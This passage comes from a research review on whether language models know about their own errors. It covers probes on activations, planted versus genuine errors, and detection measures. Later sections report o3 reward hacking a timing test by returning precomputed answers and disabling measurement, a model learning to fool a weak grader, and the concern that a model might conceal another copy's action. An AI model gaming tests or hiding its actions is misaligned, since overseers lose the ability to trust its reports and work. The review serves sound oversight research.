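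The theory has serious problems, starting with its description of the model. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the running sum goes from layer to layer within one token, not from one token's state to the next as in the equation above. Tokens influence later ones through attention and the text itself.

The proof also assumes the asymmetry it is supposed to explain. It treats an external error as a fixed token in the input and an internal error as a disturbance in the model's state. But once the model generates a token, that token becomes fixed input, just like one a user typed.

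The theory's explanation of why "Wait" works is internally inconsistent. Under the theory, a correction marker works if its relative effect on the model's state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so practically any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is then vacuous, but their theorem predicts a blind spot only in this range. They demonstrate the threshold at ρ = 0.95, where the theorem predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. In the proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold and then reverse the inequality.

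Their tests provide little support. They report ρ for four language models:

| Model | ρ | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The pattern matches the theorem, but both models with a high ρ are ordinary and both with a low ρ are reasoning models, so knowing which models had learned to reason at length would predict the result just as well. Petrova and Vejsiu also report that predictions match measured rates to within 3.2%, but that figure comes from a line they fitted to the data afterwards. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is.

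Some of the measurements are also hard to believe. The four models' blind spots average 35.7%, but the main results table lists a starting value of 64.5% for them, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 different models. The value after adding "Wait", 6.9%, equals 64.5% reduced by Tsui's 89.3%. Until someone reproduces the measurements, the theory adds nothing to the evidence on what causes the blind spot.

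### Why reasoning helps correction more than ratings

Reasoning models correct planted errors well, but in the self-attribution study, a larger reasoning budget did not consistently make Claude Sonnet 4 rate its own risky code more strictly. The experiments differ in several ways, so these findings may not conflict.

Reasoning probably helps on Tsui's benchmark because it makes the model check its output. A request for a rating already does that, so reasoning adds less there. The word "Wait" helped most models nearly as much as training them to reason, which fits this explanation.

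The measures differ too. A model can pass Tsui's test by recomputing the answer, but it can't rate the risk of code that way because there is no correct number to calculate.

The source of the errors may matter most. Tsui tested models on planted errors, whereas in the code-risk test the model had written the insecure code itself. Khullar and colleagues take the stronger bias on a model's own work as a sign that models somehow recognise their own answers. If a model rates familiar text as more convincing, longer reasoning may produce more arguments in that text's favour. The training experiments also suggest that the source matters, since models that had learned to correct planted errors often missed genuine ones.

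The experiments also varied reasoning in different ways. Tsui compared models with and without training in long reasoning, or the same model with reasoning on and off, while the self-attribution study varied one model's reasoning budget. Being able to reason could help a model a lot even if reasoning for longer adds little.

Evidence on self-preference doesn't settle which difference matters. More reasoning helped in tests by Chen, Wei and colleagues but not in tests by Pombal and colleagues, although both groups used tasks with checkable answers.

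## Signs of an error inside the model before anyone asks

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, its text doesn't show whether it had detected the error internally. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the error in activations recorded before anyone asks the model to check its answer. These activations often contain information that predicts whether the answer is wrong. But much of that information may reflect how hard the question is, and there is little evidence that models act on it unless asked to check.

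### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations, in this case whether an answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

*p*(wrong) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model doesn't change.

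Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four models, the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used ten datasets and the same procedure for each:

1. They asked the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and let it answer freely.
2. They compared its answer with the correct one, Hartford, and labelled it right or wrong, leaving out refusals.
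3. They recorded the model's activation at a chosen token and layer.
4. They trained the probe on these activations and labels, and used separate validation data to choose the best layer.
5. They tested the probe on new answers and calculated its AUROC.

The table shows results for the instruction-tuned models. AUROC measures how well the probe separates wrong answers from right ones, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Winobias tests whether a model works out who a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. The last column uses only the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer, without a probe.

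| Model | Test | End of question | Exact answer | Last token of reply | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | Maths | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

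The probe did best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford". But it also did fairly well at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At that point there was no error to detect, so the probe could only predict that one was likely.

The probes transferred poorly to new tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually beat guessing on another, but it rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no probe. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

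Their best evidence that a probe can detect more than difficulty is a test in which it chose among 30 answers to the same question. In some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer, using the probe's choice raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. A difficulty score alone couldn't do this, because it would be the same for all 30 answers. But the probe had learned from labelled answers which patterns to look for, and the model may have no comparable way to use those patterns.

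### Provisional answers in reasoning models

A reasoning model often produces several provisional answers in its working. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They tested QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split the working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each part, and read the last-layer activation at the end of the part.

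The next table shows the AUROC for the distilled version of Llama 8B. Each row is a probe trained on one dataset, and each column is a test dataset. AIME contains difficult competition problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

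The probes transferred well between the two easier maths sets, but those trained on maths did poorly on logic. Oddly, the probe trained on logic did better on all three maths sets than on logic itself. The AIME results come from only 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also took readings before the model had stated its answer. On MATH, predictions from these readings were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a part, and accuracy peaked at 79%. About 77% of the provisional answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well as the peak. AUROC is the better measure here because it doesn't reward such a rule.

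They then used the probe to stop the model once an answer looked reliable, which cut the generated text by 24% while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't make full use of that information. The saving comes from cutting checks that models make after reaching a right answer, whereas in the blind spot a model stops checking while its answer is still wrong.

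### Difficulty, topic and timing

A model gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so a probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies reporting successful probes don't control for difficulty, even though it can be read from activations.

The topic of a question can cause the same problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can do well on this test by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper proposes training a second classifier on visible features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords, and counting only what the probe adds to that classifier's performance.

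Probes have done poorly in simple comparisons of this kind. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions to logic problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so the errors were easy to see. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs.

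*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe could predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task before the model wrote any code, and that prompt length explained little of the probe's success. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, so the probe may still be detecting how hard the task is. It also can't detect a particular mistake, because the model hasn't written any code yet.

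A stricter control compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps topic and difficulty fixed. Even then, a probe may detect something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. In 78% of 237 pairs, the model committed to a result earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe identified the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in 52% of the others, about the same as guessing. It was apparently detecting how soon the model would commit to an answer.

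The same issue affects a much stronger claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), that models detect errors in their own reasoning but still express confidence in it. On maths problems, the paper's probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 at the end of the working and 0.79 at the end of the first step. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

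The claim that the error was invisible in the text is based on a text classifier that reached only 0.59 on the first step. But that classifier relied on which words appeared and how often, so it couldn't check whether a step was valid. Among solutions to the same problem, wrong ones generally had higher error scores than right ones. The difference ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations across four models, with only 13 to 24 usable problems for each. In a reasoning model, wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores, but the difference wasn't significant.

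The probe was also poor at choosing between attempts. With 12 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, picking the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was right for 88% of the problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick. A probe that detected errors in individual solutions should have done much better, so this one was probably detecting mainly how hard each problem was.

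### Whether the model uses the signal

Information can be present in a model's activations without influencing its output. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick one of about 50 candidate values. When it picked the wrong one, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes also detected planted errors, with detection scores above 0.91 in every model, even for types of error they were not trained on. The signal rises sharply between the first two layers, so it may come from something as simple as a number that doesn't match the numbers before it. The paper claims only that probes can read the signal, since this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose the next word.

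Yuan and colleagues tested whether the error signal affects the model's behavior by changing it in two ways. They steered the model away from the error direction, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. They also replaced activations from a wrong solution with ones from a right solution. An equal mix of the two sets of activations reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

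That goes further than the evidence, because an intervention that leaves the model unable to write coherently can't show which signals it was using. In one of their tests, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on a small set of problems.

The most informative test of whether a model uses these signs is *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 factual questions from TriviaQA, then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it flagged about a third of its errors.

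One study trained a probe on the newline token immediately after the answer. The request to verify came later, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the request could not have affected the probe's reading. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those the model would flag from those it would accept with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from the model's visible behaviour. A separate estimate of how likely the model was to know the answer did not explain why the probe could predict whether the model would change its answer.

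To test whether the model used this information, the researchers corrupted the answer tokens, which nearly eliminated error detection. They then restored the original activations one position at a time. The table shows the results at the best layer for each position. The measure *d*′ shows how well the model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, and a value of zero means no separation.

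| Activation restored | *d*′ |
|---|---|
| No corruption | 1.17 |
| None | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 |

Restoring the newline recovered about 74% of the model's ability to detect its errors. A probe could also predict the verdict from two later positions, but restoring them had no effect. A probe can therefore read the information equally well at several positions when only some of those positions affect the verdict.

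In the opposite test, replacing the newline's activation with an average had almost no effect, so the newline isn't essential. But replacing the activations of both the newline and the last answer token did more damage than replacing the answer token's alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal.

This is good evidence that a model can judge its answer before anyone asks it to, and that it uses that judgment when asked. It doesn't show that the model usually detects its errors. The model accepted two-thirds of its wrong answers, and for most of those the internal signal also pointed towards acceptance.

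The readings come from the model rereading a finished answer, not from the model writing it. The experiment also measured the signal's effect on a verdict the model had been asked to give, so it leaves open whether the signal affects what a model writes when nobody asks for a verdict. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the signal by rechecking their work, but they did not test this.

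There is some direct evidence that one reasoning model uses specific internal components to check its own work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle with DeepSeek-R1's method. They could switch off its self-verification by disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The model always wrote its working in the same format, which made these heads easier to find than they would be in a general-purpose model.

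A signal that rises just before a correction is weaker evidence. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 cases in which a model drifted off topic under steering and then corrected itself. Certain internal features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in comparison cases without a correction. But prefilling similar off-topic text was enough to make the model start again, so it may have been reacting only to the text itself.

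### A probe that did not predict corrections

In their relabelling study, Chen and colleagues looked for an internal sign of which trials would end in an explicit correction. They had given Qwen2.5-72B 30 maths problems under five conditions, for a total of 150 trials. For each trial, they averaged the final-layer activations over the closing messages, which contained the wrong claim and the audit instruction. They trained a probe on all but one problem and tested it on the one left out.

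The probe was right 57.3% of the time. The model failed to correct the claim in 57.3% of the trials, so always predicting "no correction" would have done equally well.

This result is weak evidence about whether the model had detected the error. At the published correction rates, a rule that predicted a correction only when the claim was labelled as a memory would have been right 65.3% of the time. The probe failed to capture even that pattern, although relabelling shifted the activations slightly. Each trial had 8,192 numbers, far too many for a probe to learn from so few examples, and averaging over tokens could have hidden a signal at any single token. In the Gemma experiment, the useful signal was at specific tokens and strongest in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues accept that the internal mechanism remains unresolved and say that a deeper analysis would have needed more computing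 power than they had.

### Disowning a planted word

A model could also use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own. The prefill experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that Claude models do this to some extent. The models were less likely to deny that a prefilled word was their own when the researcher had inserted the matching concept into their earlier activations.

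The experiment used 50 sentences, each paired with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Claude had to say what word came to mind as it read the sentence, and the researcher made the insertion on the words of that sentence. When Claude accepted the forced word, it sometimes also invented a reason the word had come to mind.

Two controls make the result more convincing. One inserted the activation for an unrelated word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other inserted the matching word's activation only after the forced reply, while Claude read the question about it, and this did not make Claude more willing to accept the word. This suggests that Claude judges whether a word was intended partly by comparing it with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say.

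Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison with a different method. As a model writes, it uses stored activations from all earlier tokens. They replaced only the activations for the user's message and left the model's reply unchanged. When a model had written its own reply to a vague prompt, substituting activations from a more specific prompt made it report that someone had prefilled the reply. When they had prefilled a reply on a specific topic, substituting activations from a prompt on that topic stopped the model from detecting the prefill.

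The paper describes this kind of ability as highly unreliable in current models. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other models. The comparison between models shows the best case, because it used whichever layer and strength of insertion gave each model the largest drop in denials. It also counted Claude as accepting the word if Claude first claimed to have meant it and then backed down. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Claude had to notice an inserted concept.

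The prefill experiment tests whether a word matches what the model was about to say, not whether the word is correct. A genuine error comes from the same activations the model would check it against, so it would normally match them and go undetected. A planted error is more likely to fail the check. The model in the 1 + 1 example might therefore deny meaning to say "The answer is 3." if asked, even though it did not correct the sum on its own.

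## What catching a mistake later shows about knowledge while acting

Most studies don't measure a model's internal activity before someone asks about an error, so their evidence that the model knew about its mistake is that it recognised the mistake later. But that recognition may depend on things the model didn't have when it gave its first answer. For example, GPT-4 rejected its own claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 in a new conversation, but it may not have known the claim was false when it wrote it.

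### The argument in steps

The argument has four steps:

1. The model produced an error.
2. When someone asks about it separately, the model identifies the error.
3. The model is therefore able to identify it.
4. The model therefore had task-time knowledge of the error.

Catching a planted error can't show that a model knew it was making a mistake, because the model didn't produce the error. Saying "that's wrong" counts as identifying an error only if the model doesn't say the same about correct answers. Even then, the model may have been able to identify the error without having done so while it was writing.

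Tsui says models "had the knowledge to catch" the genuine errors they caught in a user's message. By knowledge he means the ability to identify and fix an error, which he measures by how well a model handles errors in the user's message. In that sense, anyone who can multiply 5 by 16 knows the product is 80, even while writing 96. Task-time knowledge is a stronger claim because it requires that the information was available in usable form during the writing.

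### Planted errors and genuine errors

The easiest errors to recognise are also the ones a model is least likely to make. A model that corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message can clearly add 1 and 1. But such a model would hardly ever write 3 itself, so the test is weak evidence about its internal state when it makes a real mistake.

A model may miss its own genuine error because it can't solve the problem. In Tsui's test on genuine errors, the small models caught at most about a tenth, and he calls the rest ambiguous for this reason. Planting errors removes that ambiguity, but the model is then checking errors it didn't make.

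One way around this is to use errors on questions the model usually answers correctly. If it gets a question right in nine runs out of ten, the tenth run contains a real mistake on a problem it can evidently solve. If the model recognises that mistake later, this is still weak evidence of what it knew during the task, because it may just have solved the problem again and got it right this time.

The probabilities a model assigned when it made an error would show more about what it knew then than a later correction does. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.7 and a wrong digit 0.3. Software that chooses tokens at random according to these probabilities will pick the wrong digit in about three runs out of ten. The error is genuine, but the model gave the right digit a higher probability. If the software always takes the most probable token, a wrong digit means that the model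 gave that digit the highest probability. The model could make the same correction when questioned later in both cases, so experimenters would need to record the probabilities at the time of the error to tell them apart.

### More room to work it out

A follow-up question lets a model write more text, so it may catch a mistake by working out something it hadn't worked out when it first answered. The snowballing study by Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out, because GPT-4 usually committed to an answer in its first word and the follow-up asked about only a single division.

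Extra working is least likely to explain a later correction when the problem is trivial. In Tsui's 1 + 1 example, the model's reply to the user opens with "I'm afraid that's not correct", before any written calculation, so the model didn't need extra working to reject the answer 3. But a model that corrects a count of seating arrangements may have needed most of its reply to do so.

Chen and colleagues controlled for this more directly. Every condition ended with the same audit instruction and let the model write a new reply, so the chance to do extra working can't explain why models rejected a claim more often under some labels than others.

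They also tested Chain-of-Verification, a method that adds a lot of computation. The model writes questions about its intermediate values, answers each one in a fresh context, and sees those answers before the audit instruction. This made explicit correction rarer in all four models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 82.4% to 35.3%, though on only about 17 tasks, and GPT-4o's fell from 31.6% to 11.1%. More computation can evidently help a model reach the right value without leading it to identify the earlier wrong one.

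There is slight evidence that a model sometimes recognizes the mistake during its reply. When the wrong claim was in a memory entry, Qwen2.5-72B gave words of agreement such as "Indeed" a combined probability of about 23% as the start of its reply, compared with 0.1% at baseline. Yet it went on to reject the claim most often in this condition. Agreement would be an odd way to begin if the model had already settled on a rejection. But "Indeed" may only acknowledge that the memory contains the claim, and the pattern didn't appear in the other three models Chen and colleagues examined.

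### A question that hints at an error

Asking a model whether a line is correct suggests that the line might be wrong, and asking it to find problems suggests this more strongly. In one of Huang and colleagues' transcripts, a request to find problems led GPT-3.5 to reject its own correct calculation. A model that changes its answer after such a request may be responding to the request rather than to anything it knew.

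Tsui didn't explicitly ask for a check, but a wrong answer in a user's message still invites one. The self-attribution study used a more neutral request, since asking the model to rate a patch from 0 to 10 doesn't presuppose a fault. Khullar and colleagues also varied the baseline prompt by telling the model that another model had written the work or asking it to judge objectively or fairly, but these changes had only minor effects. The wording of the request is therefore unlikely to explain why ratings in a fresh context differed from those in the original conversation.

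Two of the warnings Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B to distrust earlier reasoning contained an open hint. Even so, the model named the planted error less often with these warnings than with the audit instruction.

This may be weaker evidence against the idea that hints produce recognition than it looks, because the original instruction told the model to identify any wrong result explicitly and these warnings did not. Qwen may have acted on the hint and recalculated the answer, with no reason to mention the old value.

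### The finished text is there to read

A model that has written "5 × 16 =" has to predict what comes next. Once it has written "96", it can read the whole equation and check it. Predicting and checking are different tasks, and a model can be better at checking.

In the experiments by Tsui, by Chen and colleagues, and by Khullar and colleagues, the model could read the finished text in every condition compared, so being able to read it can't explain the differences between conditions. It can still explain why a model recognises an error that it failed to avoid while writing. A follow-up question can't rule out this explanation for a genuine error, because it can only be asked after the model has made the error.

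Kumaran and colleagues' probe on Gemma 3 27B ruled out the later request as the source of the signal, but it too read activations from after the answer was complete.

When a model notices its mistake matters more in longer outputs. A one-word answer is finished as soon as the error appears. An agent that makes a mistake in its third step and then works for another hour has plenty of time to notice it. If it notices in the fourth step, it knows about the mistake while doing the rest of the job. A claim that a model "knew" about a mistake should therefore specify when it knew.

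### Readiness to object

The blind spot may also arise because a model objects more readily to an error that someone else appears to have made, even though it recognises the same error equally well in its own output. Unlike the other explanations, this one allows that the model may have known about the error while doing the task and lacked only a reason to mention it.

A model that catches a mistake later may have known about it while acting, but it may equally never have checked its own line. A user's claim may prompt the model to check as well as to object, and a correction rate can't separate the two effects. The relabelling experiment shows that a change of role can make models object more often, and Tsui's "Wait" result shows that they can also do so without that change.

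Khullar and colleagues provide the best evidence that readiness isn't the whole explanation. If the model had only rated all its patches higher, it would still have ranked them equally well. But the AUROC was lower in the original conversation than in a fresh context, so the model was worse at telling its good patches from its bad ones, unless a ceiling effect accounts for the drop.

If a model separates right answers from wrong ones better in a new conversation than in the one where it did the task, a fresh-context review will overstate the knowledge it could use during the task.

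### Different standards for writing and judging

The argument also assumes that a model applies the same concepts when it writes and when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this by measuring how consistently each of ten frontier models applied 491 concepts when generating an output and when later evaluating it. Consistency varied substantially between models.

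If a model applies a concept inconsistently, its later verdict on its output is poor evidence about what guided its writing. It may reject the output because it now uses the concept differently. A more consistent model gives better evidence about its own standard, but that standard can be wrong.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models were also more vulnerable to physician-validated mistakes in a clinical setting. This shows that a model can agree with itself and still be unsafe to rely on, and such a model will tend to approve its own error when asked. The finding is a correlation across a small number of models, so it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

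### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a model flags 20% of its wrong answers when asked in the original conversation and 60% when asked in a new one. It seems to recognise three times as many errors then. Tsui's formula, applied to these flagging rates instead of accuracies, would give a blind spot of 67%, close to his average of 64.5%.

Suppose the model also raises false alarms, flagging 2% of its correct answers in the original conversation and 15% in the new one. The table applies the invented rates to 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

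| Where the model is asked | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 53% | 1.2 |
| New conversation | 60 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 31% | 1.3 |

The last column gives *d*′, the measure of sensitivity from the Gemma experiment. To see how it works, imagine that the model gives each answer a suspicion score and flags those above some threshold. Wrong answers have higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, *d*′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

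*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the model flags. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the original conversation, *d*′ is −0.84 − (−2.05), or about 1.2. In the new conversation, it is 0.25 − (−1.04), or about 1.3.

The model is therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in both places. A model with a constant *d*′ of 1.25 could produce nearly the same rates just by lowering its threshold. It would flag 21% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones at the strict threshold, and 58% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones at the lenient threshold.

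The extra flags are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. In the new conversation, the model flagged answers on slight suspicion. It rejected 135 correct answers along with the 60 errors, so more than two-thirds of its flags were mistaken, and it would be generous to say that it "knew" about each error.

Tsui, Chen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested recognition only on errors, so their results can't provide a false-alarm rate. This matters least for Tsui's results, because a model usually has to reach the right answer to get credit.

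Other studies did include correct answers, among them the revision experiments and Khullar and colleagues' test of code correctness, though not their test of code risk. Gemma 3 27B flagged about a third of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, so its flags are considerably more informative than the invented model's. Correct answers matter most when a study compares two conditions, because without them a change in the threshold for flagging answers can look exactly like a change in knowledge.

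### Agreeing that a correct solution is wrong

Models sometimes "recognise" mistakes that don't exist. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Creativity or Brute Force?* with brainteasers from a puzzle website. Among the 50 hardest, they found 14 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had solved incorrectly. They then gave models o3's flawed solution and a correct one written by a person, and asked them to use the second to correct the first.

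All six models described o3's solution as wrong, and three of them produced valid corrections in more than 80% of cases. Han and colleagues then swapped the two solutions, asking the models to correct the human's correct solution and presenting o3's flawed one as the reference. More than 60% of the time, the models described the correct solution as wrong, which Han and colleagues call a false confession. The models very rarely upheld the correct solution and rejected the flawed one.

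The name is a little misleading, because people wrote the correct solutions, so the models weren't disowning their own work. The sample was also small, and an official-looking answer is a much stronger hint than an ordinary request to check. But across the two versions, the models mostly agreed with whichever claim the prompt made, so their admission of an error when the claim was true doesn't show that they had found the error themselves.

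### Silence is not ignorance

If a model doesn't flag an error in the same conversation, that also doesn't show that it was unable to identify the error, or even that it failed to do so.

A model can leave an error uncorrected even when it is able to find it. Chen and colleagues planted a wrong claim, let the model continue for two turns without asking it to check anything, and kept only the tasks in which it didn't correct the claim. When they then added the audit instruction without relabelling anything, Claude Sonnet 4 named the error in about half of the trials on these tasks.

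The models also seemed to keep this ability as the conversation continued. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the claim one turn later, Llama-3.3-70B's gains all stayed the same or grew slightly, with the gain from a memory entry rising from 87 to 93 percentage points.

A model can also correct an error without announcing it. Llama-3.3-70B often reached the right final answer without naming the wrong line. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* describes a range of styles in ordinary models, from correcting a planted error implicitly to writing that they thought they might have made a mistake.

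A model may also stay silent to conceal a problem. Khullar and colleagues cite a concern in AI safety that a capable model might choose not to report an action when it infers that another copy of itself took it. They think this is unlikely to explain their own results, which seems right for lenient ratings of ordinary code. But an observer who sees only a favourable rating can't tell whether the model missed the problem or chose not to report it.

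A model's failure to flag an error is not a sign that it recognised the error. For most of the wrong answers that Gemma accepted, its internal signal also favoured acceptance, so it probably hadn't detected an error.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

The same argument appears in discussions of rule-breaking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks, describes models that got high scores by exploiting flaws in a test, known as reward hacking. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time.

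METR asked o3 ten times afterwards whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR concludes that on many tasks o3 seems perfectly aware that it is cheating.

All ten answers judge the same plan, so they show that o3's verdict was stable but not that it would condemn ten different plans. The question also drew o3's attention to the user's intention, and o3 could read the finished plan. METR reports no comparison with honest plans, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But the question alone evidently didn't force a "no", because on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its reward hacking was in line with what users wanted.

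Evidence from the time of the act is more convincing than the follow-up. In its code comments, o3 explained that the program would return a precomputed answer if it could find one, and that disabling the timing step meant the grader's calls would have no effect. It therefore had usable information about what the code did. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR also found reasoning about reward hacking in samples of o3's hidden reasoning.

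A model can know what its code does without knowing that the user would object. METR says models might treat some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. To make the intention clearer, METR added instructions to another task and ran o3 20 times with each one. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to reward hack.

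In those runs, the prompt included what the user wanted before o3 acted. This rules out missing instructions as an explanation, without relying on o3's answer to a later question. But it doesn't show that o3 connected the instruction to its plan. A model can have a rule in its context without applying it, much as it can have a wrong line in its context without checking it.

Some reward hacking came from a false belief. In a set of programming contests, the agent often wrongly assumed that the test contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating. Asking the model about its intentions would be reasonable here, but the model would have to distinguish what it was trying to do from what it did.

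### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) had an OpenAI model answer a request and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. Another model judged the report's accuracy, and the researchers rewarded accurate reports in training. They tested the trained model in unfamiliar situations that sometimes led to bad behaviour, such as reward hacking or made-up facts.

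The model confessed fairly well before this training and somewhat better afterwards. When Joglekar and colleagues examined the incorrect confessions, they found no deliberate omissions. The errors seemed to come from confusion or ambiguity, and a later check of the model from before the training gave the same result. The training may therefore have made the model more thorough rather than more honest.

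A model that learns to inspect its answers more carefully will confess to more failures, even if it knew nothing more about them while it was answering. Training a model to confess could therefore make its confessions more useful but weaker evidence of what it knew while answering.

In one experiment, a model had to write a certain number of words per line, and it gradually learned to fool a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number. Over the same period, the share of these failures it confessed to rose to 100%. The model could have found the failures by counting the words in its finished answer, without having known while writing that the count was wrong.

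The 100% also covers only answers that had the wrong number of words, so a model that always confessed would get the same score. The researchers have said that on some of their other tests, confessions became slightly more common even when the model hadn't misbehaved, so at least part of the improvement on those tests may come from a lower threshold for confessing.

### An experiment that would support the inference

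An experiment could test for task-time knowledge by reading a signal before the error and changing it to see whether the model acts differently. It would need five parts:

1. The model answers many questions several times, and the experimenters keep questions that it usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong. This gives them genuine errors on problems within its ability, along with correct answers to the same questions.
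2. They record the model's token probabilities and activations just before each error, just after it, and at the matching points in the correct answers.
3. They ask about both the wrong and the correct answers, in the original conversation and in a fresh context. The request and the limit on further working stay the same, and they report hits and false alarms for each.
4. They train a probe on other questions to predict, from the activations before the error, which answers will turn out wrong. Comparing answers to the same question prevents the probe from succeeding by measuring difficulty.
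5. They strengthen or weaken that signal before the model commits to the error, let it continue without asking it to check, and compare the results with a random change of the same size.

Suppose the signal is present before the error, strengthening it makes the model avoid the error more often without spoiling its correct answers, and weakening it has the opposite effect. The model would then have had relevant information in a form that could influence what it wrote. If the signal appears only after the error, experimenters could test whether the same change there makes the model retract the mistake. If it does, that would support the narrower claim that the model knew about the mistake while finishing the output.

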